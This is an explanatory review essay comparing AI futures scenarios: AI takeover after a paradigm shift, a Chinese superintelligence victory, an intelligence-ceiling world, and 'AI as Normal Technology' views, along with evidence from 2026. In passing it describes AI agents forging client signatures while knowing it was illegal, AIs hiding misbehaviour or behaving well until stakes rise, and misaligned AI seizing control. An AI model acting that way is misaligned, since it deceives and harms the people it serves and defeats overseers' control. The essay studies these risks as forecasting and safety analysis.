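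By early 2034 China has taken the lead in AI chip production. The United States spends two or three times as much on chips, but American companies pay $2,500 for computing power that costs Chinese companies $500. Later that year the United States expects to lose the race and steps up its sabotage of Chinese AI companies. China discovers the sabotage, retaliates through its own spies, and blockades Taiwan, which cuts America's supply of new AI chips by 40%. Sabotage slows both countries, but China is the first to fully automate AI research.

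By April 2035 China has an AI researcher far better than any human. It is still built on neural networks, so about ten years of work on aligning and controlling this kind of AI still applies. Researchers can look inside the models, detect signs of deception during training, and steer them away from it. The resulting AIs understand their rules and want to follow them. They spend about half their time on alignment and explain their work to teams of Chinese researchers and political leaders.

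In June these AIs produce a cheap superintelligence. The United States is four months behind, which is now a very large gap. The United States attacks Chinese data centres with smuggled drones and robots but fails to stop the training. China's leaders give the superintelligence control of nearly a billion robots, and it builds an economy that doubles in size every month. When the United States threatens missile strikes, China shows that it can shoot down even intercontinental missiles, and the United States surrenders.

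People survive, and most live well. China governs 90% of the galaxies it can reach and gives the rest to other populations (95% and 5% in Dean's summary). Its superintelligence enforces basic rules against suffering and against building a rival. Dean considered this roughly the most likely outcome of a Chinese victory, and argued that a much worse one would probably require leaders who valued suffering for its own sake. Kokotajlo agreed that this might be the most likely outcome but was quite worried about much worse ones. His worry seems justified, since indifferent or vengeful leaders can also cause a great deal of suffering. Even in Dean's version, a small group that nobody can remove decides everyone else's future.

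### Why the same date leads to opposite outcomes

Both branches start in January 2033 with the same AI, after the same years of preparation. In one, AI wipes out humanity, and in the other, people keep control of it. A change of paradigm, the basic method by which AI learns, explains part of the difference, while the arrival date can't, because it is the same in both. In the fast branch, the company trains a new kind of AI after thinking about it for two months, whereas the AI that becomes dangerous in the slow branch resembles the AI researchers have studied for a decade.

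A common reason for thinking that later arrival is safer is that researchers will have more time, but the extra years help much less if researchers spend them studying a kind of AI that companies then abandon. A longer wait also makes such a change more likely. If, for illustration, each year brings a 5% chance that a new paradigm makes most existing safety research useless, the chance of this happening before superintelligence arrives is 5% if it is one year away and about 30% if it is seven years away. Waiting could still reduce the overall risk, but by less than it would if the research were sure to stay useful.

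Dean changes more than the paradigm between the two branches, so the story doesn't isolate the paradigm's effect. Going from automated coding to superintelligence takes about seven months in the fast branch and 29 in the slow one. In the fast branch, the later SuperCoder models are also misaligned before the new algorithm appears. Ten years of research on the old paradigm had not been enough by the spring of 2033, so some of the success in the slow branch must come from the two extra years.

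The winning country also differs, though Dean explained that he doesn't think China is inherently better at preventing AI takeover. A fast takeoff makes AI harder to control and favours the United States, which starts with more computing power. A slow takeoff gives whoever is ahead more time to work on alignment, and gives China time to use its robots and factories.

The leaders' safety plans can't explain the difference either. Dean labels them with categories from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). In Plan C, the leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety, and in Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. The company in the fast branch follows Plan C with a lead of about two months. In the slow branch, China follows its own version of Plan B, but it is only four months ahead when it trains its superintelligence.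 The slow branch goes well because the existing research still works, and China would have had little time to replace it if it had failed.

### How likely a new paradigm is

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a much fuller case for a change like the one in the fast branch. He argues that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent, and he points to the human brain as proof that a better method exists. Humans invented farming, science and computers with one basic brain design, which hardly changed after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, so he expects the underlying learning method to be fairly simple.

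If Byrnes is right, the change would be more abrupt than anything in Dean's story. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI of the new kind. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research, whereas he reads *AI 2027* as requiring millions. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then build superintelligence, so watching the largest data centres would do little good. He also expects the new AI to be much more prone to scheming. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he adds that many of the reasons to feel good about current language models have been weakening even without a new paradigm.

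Byrnes thinks such a powerful method could still be undiscovered. He concedes that such late breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but he gives wheels on suitcases as an example of an idea that people could have had many years earlier. Researchers were also confused for decades about causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from mere correlations, before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. In Dean's version existing AI discovers the new paradigm, whereas Byrnes expects language models to help only as other research tools do. Byrnes adds that he cares less about who makes the discovery than about what happens afterwards.

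In the *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026), Byrnes kept his main prediction that the next generation of AI will be qualitatively different, although his interviewer had been surprised by how capable and well-behaved current coding agents were.

The change might also be less sudden than he expects. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggested that companies could combine a brain-like method with language models, or train it on far more examples of human behaviour than a person ever sees. Progress would then be more gradual, and researchers would have intermediate systems to study.

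A new paradigm would probably keep something from the old one too. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) compares AI methods to a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 to models that reason in text in 2024. Human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. The essay is about whether a new paradigm would delay advanced AI, but the same tree applies to safety research. Methods for examining the inside of a neural network might survive a change that makes reading a model's written reasoning useless. In Dean's story, the switch to neuralese has already made such reading useless by 2028, long before either branch begins. Safety research can therefore lose some of its value at any point, and how much it keeps depends on which part of the technology changes.

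### Deterrence and earlier learning

Another objection, from a commenter on *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, is that China wins too easily in the slow branch. Missile defences don't stop a nuclear weapon smuggled into a port, and a country with superhuman AI might develop other cheap weapons of mass destruction even if it is behind. The leader would need a defence against all of them. The United States could therefore threaten retaliation, limit China's sabotage, and gain time to finish its own superintelligence.

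The commenter gave North Korea as a historical example. In 1994 the United States was far stronger but decided not to attack, partly because North Korean artillery could destroy much of Seoul. North Korea used the time to develop nuclear weapons. By analogy, the slow branch would end with two hostile superpowers, each with weapons that can destroy the other. This ending seems more plausible than an American surrender after a demonstration of air defences, although a superintelligence might find and disable such weapons in ways that people can't foresee. It would also make the slow branch more dangerous than Dean's ending suggests, because everyone's survival would depend on neither superpower ever carrying out its threats.

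Another commenter questioned whether AI companies could earn trillions of dollars while their products still couldn't learn on the job. Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that businesses would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI if it had human-level abilities, because office workers earn tens of trillions in wages and AI is easier to take on than a new employee. He took the companies' low revenue as evidence that AI lacked those abilities. By the same reasoning, the $10 trillion in Dean's scenario for 2032 would suggest that AI had already gained many of them.

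Dean has a partial answer, since much of the money in his story comes from consumer products and from assistants for office workers who keep their jobs. But AI does half of the 2024 economy's tasks by then, which is hard to imagine if it can't remember what it learned last week. The commenter thought continual learning would more likely start to work soon and improve gradually. In that case no breakthrough in 2033 would alert governments, and people might not notice they had lost control until some time afterward.

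## A scenario with large effects but no superintelligence

Both endings of Dean's story lead to superintelligence. In *A Medium Scenario* (June 2025), Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues imagine a world where no one ever builds it. AI takes over most work within a few years, then stops getting much smarter. They wrote the story because *AI 2027* had offered prizes for the best alternatives. They thought it nearly certain that AI would have effects at least this large within five to ten years.

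### From office agents to a basic income

The story centres on ShutAI, a stand-in for OpenAI. In autumn 2025 it sells companies an agent that does a few hours' work in minutes, though a person still has to check the results. By summer 2026, agents are about as reliable as people. In spring 2027 ShutAI releases a drop-in worker, an AI that can fill an office job much as a new employee would. Hiring for office work nearly stops within months, and people rush into the trades.

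Jobs in the trades are safe only until the winter of 2028–29, when companies release humanoid robots that can do almost any physical task a person can. The robots learn first in simulations and then in warehouses, where several hundred of them practise and share what they learn. Unemployment rises from 6% in the winter of 2026–27 to 10% a year later and 25% by the end of 2029, even though the economy is growing by 20% a year. The US government sends out four rounds of cheques before the 2028 election, and in early 2029 it introduces a basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult.

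ShutAI also runs OpenConnection, a social network with mostly AI-generated content. Older networks use user data to choose among existing videos, but OpenConnection can also use the data to make new ones, so the network becomes more addictive as it grows. In 2027 it adds artificial friends and partners that remember each user. By that summer, teenagers spend 55% more time on social media than they did before OpenConnection, and 46% of people aged 25 to 30 say they have no close human friends.

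By 2035 a third of Americans still officially have jobs, and perhaps a fifth of those do work that is arguably real. Medical research moves three times as fast as in the mid-2020s, and most cancers seem likely to become curable within a decade. But most people spend their days on OpenConnection, very few have children, and nobody expects humanity to reach other stars.

### The intelligence ceiling

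In this scenario, reliability, time horizon and intelligence are separate abilities, and intelligence means the ability to solve difficult, novel problems. Companies largely solve reliability and time horizon by 2027, but progress on intelligence stalls. About 4% of people are still smarter than the best models, and further gains are small and expensive.

Most jobs don't require exceptional intelligence, so AI can still replace most workers. The models can only just make progress in AI research, which does require it, and they waste so much computing power that the smartest human researchers remain a better investment.

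In the discussion below the story, Lenthall-Cleary explained that high intelligence might need far more compute than companies can supply, and called this possibility "plausible but far from certain". The limit would probably be fundamental, so it would also apply to a new kind of AI, but Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to need very little hardware. AI stops at a lower level in the "Plateau" scenario from CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, where it never becomes generally intelligent and settles into useful but narrow applications.

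The human brain casts doubt on the compute explanation. The story suggests that geniuses may be close to the maximum intelligence possible for a brain-sized system. Even then, AI with as much compute as a brain could reach genius level, well above the story's ceiling. *Hurtling through 2026*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that a brain performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second and that a leading AI model uses roughly 400 billion per token (a short piece of text). By these figures, a model could produce about 2,500 tokens with the computation a brain does in one second. The ceiling therefore requires AI to remain much less efficient than the brain, and nobody has shown that it must.

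### The dangers that remain

The ceiling prevents an AI takeover because AI is too bad at AI research to improve itself quickly, and no AI is clever enough to defeat governments that still control the weapons. Alignment remains unsolved. In one incident, AI agents at a law firm forge clients' signatures, and their written reasoning shows that they knew this was illegal but thought nobody would care. The authors still expect that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity, but in their scenario nobody can build one.

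A limit on AIs' intelligence protects people less than it seems to, because it doesn't limit how many AIs there are or how fast they work. Companies could run millions of fairly smart AIs that work much faster than people, and by the 2030s in this scenario, AIs also operate most of the robots. A misaligned group of them might gain a lot of power even if none of them were exceptionally intelligent.

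Terrorists in the story use AI, but the models aren't smart enough to design a biological weapon that kills more than a handful of people. However, someone who wants to kill many people may not need a new design. Models with encyclopedic knowledge and human-level reliability might be able to help them produce a known pathogen.

The models are also good enough at coding to stop most cyberattacks, and the worst attack causes a two-day blackout over an area the size of Nevada. Data from 2026 give this part of the scenario some support. According to *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note, databases of known software flaws grew considerably faster than databases of flaws attackers had exploited.

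Power becomes concentrated in a few companies and their political allies. Before the 2028 election, ShutAI sells one candidate cheap and very effective personalized advertising, while his opponent's advertisements mysteriously fail. A court orders equal access, and ShutAI's chief executive ignores the order. Company leaders don't attempt a coup, partly because the government already gives them most of what they want. Ordinary people live comfortably because supporting them costs little and enough powerful people would object to letting them starve. The scenario acknowledges that this outcome may depend on extraordinary luck.

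The birth rate also falls to nearly 0.1 children per woman, so a hundred people would have about five children in total. If the rest of the story came true, Lenthall-Cleary would give roughly a 70% chance of a population crash far worse than current forecasts, though not of extinction as a direct result. The main reason is that addictive media and artificial partners would replace many of the relationships that lead to families.

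Commenters doubted this because a basic income and robot nannies would give people more time and money to raise children. Groups that have many children for religious reasons would also keep growing. But a recovery driven by these groups would be slow, so a severe crash could still come first. If they made up 1% of the population and doubled every generation, they would need almost seven generations, or about 200 years, to match the original population.

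The authors are at least as concerned about the end of human ambition. People in 2035 have comfort and entertainment, but they no longer try to understand or explore the universe. This would be a catastrophe, in the sense of a lasting loss of control, if later generations could no longer choose differently. In the story they have few ways to do so, because the same companies supply their income, news and friends.

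### The argument from the Fermi paradox

The authors also support their view with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity has found no sign of other civilizations although the galaxy has billions of planets that might support life. Life may rarely get as far as humanity has, or civilizations like ours may rarely settle other stars. The authors think the absence of signs is easiest to explain if both are true. They reason that a superintelligence would probably spread through the galaxy and that we would have seen the results, so they conclude that technology more often leaves a species content to stay home.

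The silence is weak evidence for a ceiling. If intelligent life is extremely rare, we would expect silence whatever happens to civilizations after they invent AI. For contentment to explain the silence, it would also have to stop every civilization from expanding, including any restless groups within it. One commenter noted that robots in the story already run laboratories, so progress towards interstellar travel could continue without human effort. Engineers sketched an interstellar probe, Project Daedalus, as early as the 1970s.

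Another commenter suggested that superintelligences might destroy themselves and their surroundings in dangerous physics experiments, which would also explain the silence. Lenthall-Cleary replied that a superintelligence would have better judgement than people and face less competitive pressure to take such risks.

### The ceiling and the mathematics of 2026

In spring 2026, AI came close to the story's ceiling on a test by one of its authors. *Starburst* (Lenthall-Cleary, 2026) describes a game in which players observe the sky of a fictional universe and try to work out its laws of physics. Each new era brings better instruments, so solving the game in an earlier era takes more insight. GPT-4 solved it in era 17. By April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved it in era 10, which Lenthall-Cleary considers the level of an ordinary smart person. Lenthall-Cleary's friend Gaboriault had solved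 it in era 6, and another friend in era 5.

However, AI gained its abilities in a different order than in the story. Lenthall-Cleary found that average human intelligence had been easier to achieve than the long-term memory, learning and planning that a drop-in worker needs. The ceiling was also close to the level the two friends considered dangerous. They had planned to move to the woods if a model reached era 9, because they thought an AI clearly smarter than an ordinary smart person might make bioweapons or an attempted takeover possible.

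Results in mathematics soon provided much stronger evidence against the ceiling. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, AI was better than students but worse than professors at the end of 2025. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt still put it at about the level of contest problems. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946 and concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the counterexample's main technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture.

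In August OpenAI's Astra model solved ten major open problems in mathematics (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Several independent programs checked it, and the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) then certified it as correct. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further checks, which also covered a more general version of the conjecture.

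An AI only as intelligent as an ordinary smart person could hardly have contributed to such results, so a ceiling at that level is wrong for difficult problems in general. But in this scenario the ceiling doesn't apply to fairly narrow tasks where there is a way to check the answer or plenty of training data, and companies can make AI better than any human at them. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this, because a computer can check a proof and a company can reward AI for every correct one.

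The exception can't explain everything. A proof checker can confirm that a finished proof is correct, but it doesn't show which ideas to try. Astra was also a model that OpenAI intended to release for general use, not a specialized mathematics program. *Nobody is doing AI benchmarking right*, an essay by two of the scenario's authors, argues that high scores on narrow tests can't by themselves show general intelligence, because companies might have trained AI in just those skills. That warning is reasonable for standard tests, but less convincing for problems that defeated mathematicians for decades, since there were no known solutions to train on.

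### AI research and judgement

AI research is a more important test of the scenario because the ceiling prevents superintelligence mainly by keeping AI bad at AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI designs experiments and learns from the results. AI models and 24 human experts worked on eight research problems, with at least two experts attempting each one. The models were then compared with the best expert attempt at each problem. Everyone used the same AI programmer to run the experiments, so differences in coding skill didn't affect the comparison.

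To reach the same results, the best experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each attempt by the model cost about $280, compared with more than $9,000 for an expert. In the story, by contrast, AI in 2027 wastes so much compute on research that the smartest people are the better choice.

The experts were experienced researchers, but not necessarily the smartest people in the field, and the problems were easier to score than most research. The AI also didn't have to decide which problems were worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, was about half as efficient. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts didn't try this harder version, so it's unclear whether AI would lose its advantage over them.

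None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined contained a component that was new to the scientific literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either, so this finding does little to support the ceiling. Relative to the experts, the final quality of AI's results has doubled about every 15 months, while its efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025. AI's speed at reaching expert results may therefore be improving much faster than its ability to surpass them.

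AI does worse when nobody can easily check the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for random guessing. A commenter objected that the researchers had discussed and revised their judgements, while the models couldn't. The test also scores models against the researchers' opinions, so it would penalize a model whose judgement was better than theirs.

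AI's ability varies even within physics. In a talk hosted by OpenAI, the MIT doctoral student Gabriel Manso described testing GPT-5.5 on questions from 260 recent papers in seven fields. The model did better in quantum physics than in general relativity.

A weaker version of the ceiling could still be true: AI might far surpass people where feedback is quick and clear, but remain ordinary where results take years or experts disagree. Most of the story's economic changes could still happen, perhaps years later than in the story, but people would be much less safe. A good deal of AI research provides quick feedback, so AI could still speed up its own development. Safety research depends more on judgements that are hard to check, so it could fall behind.

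## The case for slow progress over decades

In *A Medium Scenario*, AI spreads through the economy within a few years but stops getting smarter. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but they expect its effects on work and society to take decades. They describe this as their median outcome and decline to give probabilities. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal".

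### From new methods to changed workplaces

The argument for slow progress separates stages that forecasts often merge. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn these methods into applications that people can use. Individuals and firms then adopt the applications, and their use spreads through society over time. Methods can improve suddenly, but each later stage has its own speed limit.

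AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. A sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic shows why caution can be reasonable. It performed well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis.

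AI also needs time to learn from the real world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more conditions and collect more data. But that loop took over two decades because developers could safely expand the driving only a little in each round.

Organisations change slowly even when safety isn't the problem. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor saw signs of a similar delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Much of the knowledge in a firm is unwritten, so developers may have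 to adapt AI separately to each industry or even each firm.

The figures from 2024 are weak evidence about adoption in late 2026. The historical pattern is better evidence, but earlier technologies couldn't help with their own adoption. AI that writes software and redesigns office procedures could shorten some of the delays in adoption, though it would have less effect on how long a clinical trial or a new law takes.

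### Control without out-thinking AI

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between capability and power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They say people would lose control of AI in two steps: more capable systems gain more power, and then they use it against human interests. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think the first step is unavoidable, so they try to give AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI from gaining the power, as when a bank denies an AI access to an account, which the bank can do without being smarter than the AI.

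Engineers already have many ways to control AI systems. They can give a system access only to what it needs for its task, make its actions reversible, use simpler, more reliable AI to monitor more capable AI, and build in automatic stops like the ones that halt trading when markets move too sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every AI decision, because either the approval would become a formality or companies that required it would lose to less careful competitors. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI what to do and supervising it.

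They also doubt that AI will outwit people who have AI tools of their own. They think few real tasks are like chess, where speed gives machines a decisive advantage. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions make their view testable, but an AI might gain power in other ways, such as hacking. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they note that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding software flaws.

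They expect market forces to encourage good control, because unreliable products lose customers. Waymo, the most cautious of four self-driving car companies they compare, became the most successful. But they concede that social media companies neglected safety and still prospered, partly because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product. Harms from an AI that hid its misbehaviour would also be hard to trace.

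### Erdil's longer wait

Ege Erdil, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, argued that AI able to do everyone's work is probably far away. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), his median for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years, and he gave a 30% chance of it within ten. That was shorter than his median of 40 years in *AI Timelines*, an earlier exchange about when AI could do 99% of remote jobs. In that exchange, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's median was 13 years and Kokotajlo's was four.

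Erdil used revenue to gauge whether AI can do every remote job, because no benchmark measures this. He estimated that people whose jobs can be done from home earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and AI that replaced them might generate similar revenue. If the chip company Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its past average rate, it would reach $20 trillion a year in seven or eight years. But such rapid growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s and, after inflation, at most twice more in the following 25 years.

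On the curve Erdil found most plausible, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings take about 26 years on this curve, compared with seven years at a constant growth rate.

His second argument is that AI will probably need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces. He based this on Moravec's paradox, the pattern that computers far outperform people at tasks human brains didn't evolve to do, but have much less of an advantage at tasks that come naturally to us. Erdil estimated that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at online research that takes many steps. By his figures, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 had the computing power of about four million brains. If prices fall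 and spending is $10 trillion a year, the world's chips could have about ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years.

On some long tasks, such as the research problems in *TasteVal*, AI has since kept a larger cost advantage than one would expect from this argument. But most jobs also include work that is harder to define.

Erdil also doubted that automating AI research alone would speed up progress much. He thought AI research would be about as hard to automate as other remote work, and that it would run short of data and of computing power for experiments. He called these arguments "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that within a decade algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months while computing power no more than doubled. In his 2026 discussion with Kokotajlo, he gave at least the same chance of a software-driven explosion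 within three years. The two forecasts may define the event differently, but he seems to have become less confident that progress will be slow.

### The catastrophes they take seriously

Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned about people who use AI carelessly or for their own ends. An AI agent that controlled nearly every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data. Competing companies might also neglect safety, as mining and steamboat companies did before regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for countries to compete at the expense of safety, because an accident mainly harms the country that allowed it. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, so it can't show that the risk of war is low.

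"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses, surveillance and the decline of democracy will matter far more than catastrophic risks. These harms could be extremely serious, but according to the paper, they are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It gives the example of the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until better measurements all but ruled that out. The paper argues that organisations will test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. In its example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would be shut down long before anyone let it run a factory. The paper treats deception as an engineering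 problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect lies.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects both to classing some risks as speculative and to giving those risks low priority. The asteroid example supports this objection, because a 2% chance of collision was a good reason to keep measuring, and the measurements could have shown that a collision was certain. Tests on minor tasks also can't catch an AI that behaves well until the stakes are high.

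The AI pioneer Yann LeCun has other reasons for thinking the risk is manageable. He expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as spam filters block unwanted email. He also thinks breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Both reasons appear in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which used language models to break down arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast.

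Koçak and colleagues compare him with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody can control superintelligence permanently. The two agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. If a misaligned AI could gain control in weeks, there might be no time for countermeasures.

### Resilience instead of restriction

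Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They think companies can't reliably prevent misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish an advertising campaign from a scam, so it makes more sense to improve email filters, browsers and staff training.

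Restricting access to AI would also be difficult and could create new risks. To limit the spread of nuclear weapons, governments needed a treaty, international inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Their task was easier because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that governments would need ever stricter controls, eventually including limits on what research people may publish. Restrictions could also leave a few companies in charge of the most powerful AI, so that one leak or flaw would affect everyone.

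They point out that people largely dealt with earlier computer worms by improving software, not by restricting computers. They want governments to help hospitals, schools and power grid operators find their weaknesses before attackers do. Against biological attacks, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biological material and closer tracking of dangerous substances. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

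They concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, and that the US government has done little to build resilience. Their argument therefore shows how society could reduce the risk of misuse, but not that the risk is already low.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the timeline, delaying access to a dangerous model by a few months achieves little, but the same delay could be very valuable if superintelligence is only a year or two away. They still see some value in testing models before release, because it gives defenders time to prepare.

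The two goals conflict most over open models, whose weights anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open models because these increase competition and help defenders. But they acknowledge that open models could make superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course. Open models could also be dangerous without superintelligence. In one ending of the plateau scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, people remove the safeguards from an open model in late 2027 and start a wave of automated hacking.

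### Research does not have to wait for the economy

The main objection to the slow view is that an AI company can automate its own research long before the rest of the economy has adopted AI. Its staff already work with software, they can use a model before its release, and they don't need to persuade any customers. If AI took 40 years to spread, starting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, less than a sixth of that time would have passed by the end of 2028. Superintelligence could arrive while most firms were still learning to use much weaker models.

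Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deploying it, not developing it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say this would hold even if AI could improve itself, because many of the limits on its power are external and AI can't remove them by redesigning itself.

Slow adoption is a good argument about medicine, law and most jobs, but a much weaker one about takeover. It limits the power people give to AI, but AI might still take power by breaking into computers. An AI company also deploys its models when it uses them for research and security, even if nobody outside the company can use them.

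Evidence of faster research became stronger in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that AI's abilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. The plausible range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

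Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He thinks METR's results rule out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, since extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow research later. The results also do not yet contradict Erdil's estimate, because it concerned a tenfold acceleration.

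Two months earlier, in September 2026, Narayanan had responded to Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI was doing. He argued that automating tasks doesn't necessarily automate a whole process or speed up progress. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they release software only moderately faster, and it's unclear how much users have benefited. He also worried that researchers who all use similar models would have increasingly similar ideas. METR's report weakens part of this argument, because it found that AI's abilities were improving faster, not just that there was more code. But doubling the pace of progress is still far from AI that improves itself without people.

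Five days after METR's report, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation, STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they say they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take self-improvement seriously. But they think people and organisations will limit the pace of social change more than technology does. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the AI agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between such work and tasks whose answers are easy to check.

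In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam makes a similar objection by comparing extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data on AI's real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as either.

This is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of real project that AI can finish, but a weaker reason to expect a delay of decades. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take only 20 months if the horizon for real work doubled every four months. Naam argues that this horizon is growing much more slowly, but his comparison of growth at OpenAI covers only June to October.

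Other critics object to how forecasters think about society. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compare AGI in such forecasts to a magical solvent that dissolves human institutions. However, Mowshowitz reports that Patel, who had stressed AI's inability to learn on the job, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Narayanan has also qualified his position. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk from July, he called the normal-technology framework correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement causes a sudden break with the past. He still thinks no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work. But in his September note, he wrote that people could lose their influence over AI if it began improving itself without them. He considered such self-improvement a better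 target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. Regulating it would restrict what AI companies do in their own laboratories, even if the rest of the economy took decades to change.

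## How governments and expert panels define and weigh the middle path

Officials have to plan for AI without knowing which forecaster is right. Three sets of scenarios for 2030 can help them, and each includes at least one future between a slowdown and superhuman AI.

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (February 2026), written for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues describe four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) sets out five scenarios based on three levels of AI capability.

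The third set comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular surveys of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began with 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked them about slow, moderate and rapid progress. Narayanan, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", is a co-author.

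### What AI can do in the middle case

The OECD paper has two middle scenarios for 2030. If progress slows, AI can quickly do clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days, but it needs detailed guidance, and people review its important decisions. If progress continues, AI can do many professional computer tasks that might take a person a month. People set the goals and limits, and AI often works independently within them. It still has trouble learning on the job and coping with complicated real-world situations.

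In the UK's middle trajectory, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can automate most of what a remote worker does. It far outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics.

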